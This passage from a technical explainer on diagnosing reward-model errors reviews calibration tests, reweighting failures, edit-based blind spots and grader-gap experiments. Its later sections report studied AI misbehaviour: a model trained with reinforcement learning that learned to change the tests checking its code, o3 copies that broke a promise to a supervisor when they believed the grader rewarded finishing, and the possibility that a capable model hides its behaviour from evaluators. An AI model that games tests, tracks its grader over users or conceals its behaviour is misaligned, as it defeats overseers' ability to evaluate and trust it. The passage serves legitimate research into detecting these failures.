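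In 50 repetitions with different random samples, 95 percent intervals calculated from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value. These intervals allowed for random variation among the responses but not for the judge's bias. Calibration cut the typical error from about 0.08 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 95 percent of the calibrated intervals contained the true value when they allowed for errors in the fitted calibration curve, but only 15 to 52 percent did when the calculation treated the curve as exact. Raw scores were much better for ranking policies than for estimating the true value, and put about 91 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 94 percent after calibration.

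These interval and error figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful policy because the calibration failed on it. Its average residual was −0.31 (p < 0.001), meaning the converted scores overrated it. The other three policies passed the test. All five had answered the same prompts, so the failure came entirely from response shift. The converted scores still correctly ranked the unhelpful policy last.

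The reference standard was another OpenAI model rather than people, so the test can't detect errors that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano share. A policy designed to give terrible answers is also an easy case for the test. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o mini judge programs it had written, and used unit tests as the reference standard. The average residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), so the test also detected a much smaller error when the standard didn't depend on another model.

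A policy can pass the test and still have a biased score. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on their mean is about ±0.04 with 100 labels. The test would almost certainly detect a shift of 0.31 but would usually miss one of 0.03. Positive and negative errors can also cancel, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten groups of responses with similar scores.

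A failed test also doesn't prove that the judge has become less accurate. In the first row of the table on reusing labels, the reward model's error rates are unchanged and only the policy is worse. Yet a curve fitted on familiar data would estimate 7.6 percent bad responses instead of 10 percent, and the residual would reflect the difference. Landesberg and Narayan saw this effect in a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of answers. When the first answer won 30 percent of the comparisons in the calibration data but about 51 percent in the test data, their estimate was off by 0.14, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate was within 0.01 of the truth. When the two shares matched, their intervals were nine times narrower than the Rogan-Gladen ones. Developers can check whether the judge's accuracy changed by estimating its sensitivity and specificity from the new labels and comparing them with the old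 values.

### Why reweighting old responses failed

An alternative is to judge the new policy from responses that the old one has already generated. Each response is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so responses more typical of the new policy count for more. This kind of reweighting worked for Dudík and colleagues on tasks with a small set of possible actions. In Landesberg and Narayan's test on text, it ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, though they had expected it to work.

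A response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the new policy is 5 percent more likely than the old one to choose each token in a 200-token response, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few such responses dominate the average. For the three policies that differed substantially from the base policy, the 4,961 recorded responses gave less information than 50 equally weighted responses. Even for the copy of the base policy, where every weight should have been 1, the effective sample size was only 26 percent of the full sample, so the calculated probabilities were unreliable too.

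The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample to more than 80 percent, but the rankings were still right only 47 percent of the time. One policy reached an effective sample of 95 percent, which means that its weights varied by only about 22 percent around their average. With weights that even, the estimate is close to a plain average over the old policy's responses, no matter which new policy one is judging.

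Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage and derive a lower limit on the standard error of any such estimate. They define a region that contains 90 percent of the new policy's responses and measure the share of the old policy's responses that fall inside it. For the three substantially different policies, that share was between 19 and 49 percent, and the limit was 24 to 61 times the usual standard error. By their formula, the low share alone would at most roughly double the standard error. Most of the increase comes from differences in how the two policies' responses are spread within the region.

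Combining the old responses with new ones worked no better than using the new ones alone. So for long text, developers do better to run the new policy and label some of its responses. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work when outputs are short, when the policy chooses from a few fixed options, or when the two policies are nearly identical.

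## Changing the response or the policy to find which model erred

A labeled sample can show how far off a reward model's scores are in a new setting, but not which features of the responses cause the error or why the policy behaves as it does. To help find out, developers can edit a response and see whether its score changes, train a new policy on the same reward model and see how it behaves, or change a policy's beliefs about its grader and see whether the policy behaves differently.

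### Editing a response in two directions

Suppose a developer edits a response y to produce y′. Both answer the same prompt, so the constant C(x) cancels, and the change in score has two parts:

r̂(x, y′) − r̂(x, y) = [r*(x, y′) − r*(x, y)] + [e(x, y′) − e(x, y)].

If the edit changes only the response's form, such as its length or layout, and people would judge both versions equally good, the true score stays the same, so any change in the reward model's score is a change in its error. If the edit keeps the form but turns good advice into bad, the reward model's score should fall. If that score doesn't change, the error must have risen by as much as the true score fell.

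For example, a user asks whether a cat can have paracetamol, which is poisonous to cats. The policy correctly says no in one sentence and tells the user to call a vet. The reward model scores this answer 0.4, below the developer's cut-off of 1.0. The developer then writes the same advice as a longer answer with headings. The developer also writes a version of both the short and long answers that wrongly says a small dose is safe.

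| | One sentence | Long, with headings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Dangerous advice | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Changing the layout moves the score by 1.5 points, while reversing the advice moves it by only 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model predicts that 77 percent of people would prefer the long, dangerous answer to the short, correct one. The policy's answer therefore scored low because the reward model erred.

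If the two correct answers deserve the same score, the reward model's errors on them differ by 1.5 points, so at least one score is off by 0.75 or more. The edit doesn't show whether the reward model underrates the short answer or overrates the long one, so the developer would need human labels to find out. This pair may also be unusual, so the developer would need to repeat the test on a random sample of flagged responses.

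The test depends on the edit changing only the intended feature. Language models usually do the rewriting, and they may also fix typos or add facts. Raters who can't see the scores should check that a change of form did not affect quality. It also helps to compare the edited text with a version that the same model has edited and then changed back, so that both contain traces of the rewriting.

Editing in both directions gives stronger evidence than editing in one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models read pairs of responses and propose features that might explain why one scored higher. They then added each feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one public reward model, GPT-4o's proposals passed the first test 46 percent of the time, the second 44 percent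 and both 36 percent. The best explainer, trained on the results of such edits, passed both 48 percent of the time. Some of the failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but a plausible explanation for a low score still needs to be tested.

### Blind spots that edits have revealed

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of edits to response pairs from RewardBench. Most of the edits change both responses in the same way, so the better response should stay better even if an edit, such as adding quotation marks, makes both slightly worse. All the leading reward models they tested were less accurate on the edited pairs. The table shows the results for a reward model they trained themselves in the standard way.

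| Type of prompt | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after all edits | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Some of the edits were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a faulty one. Paraphrasing is closer to what happens when a new policy words its answers differently, and the errors it causes may partly cancel when a policy's scores are averaged.

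A preference for one format doesn't cancel in this way. In RewardBench's math pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from more than 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. A policy that solved every problem but used the heading could look worse than it was. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the accuracy it lost to edits on harder chat prompts, but lowered its accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6 to 66.4 percent.

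Dialect can also affect scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language. They translated RewardBench's prompts and responses from mainstream American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. Every model was less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

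The researchers also kept the prompt in the dialect and scored the same answer in both the dialect and mainstream English. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher on average, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. These differences can't come from C(x), because the prompt is the same. An acceptable policy would therefore get lower scores if it answered people in their own dialect.

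But the translations may have sounded unnatural, which could justify some of the lower scores. On text that people had written in both versions, six reward models favored mainstream English, nine favored the dialect and two showed no significant preference. That text came mainly from social media and had no prompts, so it is less suitable for testing how reward models score answers. Translating an answer may also change how much people like it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

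Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, avoided that problem by changing the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. If the answer is equally good for both versions of the question, any difference in score must come from the reward model. Eight of ten reward models showed a significant average difference, but its direction depended on the task. Across all ten, scores on algorithm problems were 0.43 points higher when the question was in standard English, while scores on planning problems were 0.14 points higher when it was in the dialect. The differences were at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

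Part of the difference may be in C(x), because Yang's test changes the prompt. Even so, if more users asked about algorithms in the dialect, a policy's average score could fall without any change in its answers.

Reward models may also misjudge responses because of their tone. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an older reward model with 435 million parameters, which disagreed with the human labels on 26 percent of the pairs in HH-RLHF. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made the ranking worse. A policy that gives bad news plainly could therefore score lower than a more cheerful one. But some of the disagreements are probably labeling errors. On pairs that the reward model had misranked both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34 percent of the time.

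Edits that change what a response does can also reveal errors. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) wrote instructions where obeying differs from what a person might naturally do. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in all capitals, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. "Dog" and "DOG" look almost the same, but only "Dog" follows the instruction. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often got such cases wrong. Clymer and colleagues think the models had learned to favor responses that resemble what people write on the internet. A policy that followed such instructions exactly would score poorly with these reward models. The experiments used models from the LLaMA family, so the failure rates may be out of date.

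One reward model may not share another's blind spots. *BiasReducer* (2026) tested corrections for several biases on five reward models and three benchmarks, and found that the most useful corrections differed by model and by dataset. Published blind spots are therefore best used as a source of edits to try on the reward model in use.

### Optimizing afresh against a frozen reward model

Edits test only the features someone thought to change. Optimization can find others, because it searches for whatever the reward model scores highest. Developers freeze the reward model, optimize against it in the new setting, and check the results against human judgments or an answer key.

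Suppose the original policy behaves badly in the new setting. If the newly optimized responses are good, the reward model rewards the right behavior there and the original policy is at fault. If they are bad despite their high scores, the reward model rewards the wrong behavior, as the frozen reward models did in the Atari experiments.

Best-of-n is a quick way to run the test. For each new prompt, raters compare the highest-scoring of 16 responses with a random one of the 16. If the reward model is accurate on these prompts, the highest-scoring responses should usually be better. But selection can't find a good response that isn't in the sample. If only 2 percent of the policy's responses to a prompt are good, a sample of 16 contains at least one about 28 percent of the time. Even a perfect reward model would select a bad response the other 72 percent of the time. Raters should therefore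 check whether the rejected responses included a better one.

Training a new policy allows a wider search. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined how often this succeeds in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with a known reward that they could check the result against. They first trained an agent and a reward model together, using a program that compared clips of the agent's behavior by their true reward. They then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. For each setting, they repeated the first stage ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model, for 50 retraining runs in total.

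The settings differed in how much training the original agent received between rounds of comparisons. With the same number of comparisons, more training made the original agent better but the new agents worse. In the setting with the most training, the comparisons were mostly of skilled behavior. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the poor and middling behavior that a new agent starts with, a weakness that was not visible from the original agent's success.

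In a separate environment with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave it mistakenly high scores. When retrained with a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the scores of five reward models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the originals. Averaging helped because the mistaken high scores varied between the models. The wide range of results with a single reward model shows that one retraining run may not be representative.

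### A reward model that scored worse policies higher

A new policy can also do badly because its training failed. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ruled this out in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards.

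In each cell with two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

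On every task, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the better one. If the only problem had been that training failed to find good behavior, the better policy would have scored higher. Training did find behavior that the reward model scored highly, so the error was in the reward model.

In nearly all the feeding task's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to smaller signed distances between the spoon and the mouth, and this distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. Moving the spoon behind the person's head therefore scored higher than feeding them. The test pairs came from the same kind of behavior as the training pairs, so they didn't reveal the error. Elsewhere in the experiments, a reward model with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5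 percent accuracy trained on less data.

Developers can make the same comparison for language models without a true reward. They need responses to the new prompts that people have judged good, perhaps written by experts. If the reward model scores these above the new policy's bad responses, it ranks the two correctly, and training probably failed to find the better behavior. If it scores them lower, the reward model is at fault, whether or not training also had problems.

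### When retraining gives the wrong answer

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, criticize retraining as a test because unstable training or poorly chosen settings can make a good reward model look bad. Training is also expensive, especially when repeated for several reward models.

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no training on the reward model being tested. They start with a policy that imitates rejected behavior and improve it step by step toward one that imitates preferred behavior, which gives a series of policies whose correct order they know. They then have the reward model score each policy and calculate the rank correlation between its order and the correct one. A value near 1 means the two orders agree, and a value near −1 means the reward model's order is the reverse of the correct one. They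 prove that each policy is better than the last by assuming that the preferred examples come from an expert who behaves optimally. They tested the method on grid worlds and a control task rather than language, where the preferred response in a pair is often just the less bad one.

Optimizing too far can also give the wrong answer. In the gold-model experiments, true quality often rose before it fell, so the same reward model could pass the test after light optimization but fail it after heavy optimization.

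For that reason, people should judge the new policy at several stages of optimization. If it improves at first and gets worse only after moving much further from the starting policy than the original policy did, the result is little evidence about the accuracy of the original policy's scores. If it gets worse from the beginning, the reward model is probably wrong about ordinary responses in that setting too. Good results after light optimization don't show that the reward model can judge a policy that someone else has optimized heavily.

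Penalizing a policy for leaving the range of behavior in the reward model's training data isn't a reliable safeguard. When Tien and colleagues tried this, the policy did even worse. They estimated the distance from that range with another learned model, which the policy could also exploit.

### Testing whether a policy tracks its grader

Even if a reward model judges a policy's responses correctly, the policy may behave well only because it has learned what its grader rewards. Such a policy acts exactly like one that has learned what people want, as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

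Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automatic judge in an evaluation or a monitor after release. Their test has three steps:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader favors one coding style and another party, such as users, favors the opposite.
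2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses a given style.

The styles are matters of taste, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a list comprehension (a one-line expression). The documents describe what the grader and the other party favor but never how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model may treat the same information in a prompt as a sign that it is being tested.

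The second party is needed because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards, and so follow the grader's preference to help users. Making the two preferences conflict rules out that explanation.

The researchers' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the result the grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favors it and the other party opposes it) − (rate of the style when the grader opposes it and the other party favors it).

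If one copy uses list comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the other in 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the other party. A gap of zero may mean that they have equal influence or that neither has any.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and to a version that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. That version had learned to change the tests that checked its programs instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the retrained version's average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. Both averages cover three opposing parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

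The synthetic documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the larger gap suggests the model had learned a general tendency to satisfy its grader. The effect was much weaker in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, where similar training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently noticed that this model learned reward-seeking more slowly.

The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a particular party. On the short Python tasks, it correctly identified the party in every case. On three other sets of programming tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but some bias toward the grader in the method could also explain it.

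### Why a grader-tracking policy's high score is weak evidence

Højmark and colleagues also experimented on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a programming task it could complete only with that tool. The researchers trained some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others to believe that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

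| Version | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If developers looked only at the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, they would conclude that training had made the model more honest, but the other copies show the opposite. An accurate reward model would be right to score the late version highly for keeping 91 percent of its promises. However, that score would poorly predict how the same model behaves when it believes the grader rewards something else.

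The identity S = V + E separates two problems. A policy that has learned about a blind spot in the reward model can exploit it, which makes E larger. Even if E is zero, V is the policy's true value only in the measured setting, and that value may be much lower where the policy expects a different grader or none.

A passed evaluation may therefore provide almost no evidence about which kind of policy it is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a policy tracks its grader, and that such a policy passes 95 percent of the time, while one that has learned what people want passes 98 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the policy tracks its grader is

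(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 19.5 percent.

The pass still makes it less likely that the policy is simply incompetent, because an incompetent policy would often fail.

In measuring the grader gap, the researchers assume that training on the documents changes only the beliefs they meant to change. They did not compare the trained model with the original on a broad set of unrelated prompts. The evidence that the gap grows over ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

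A small gap in a new model is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents had little effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training method many times before the test worked reliably, and the models did not always recall the new information during tasks. A more capable model might also recognize that someone had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.
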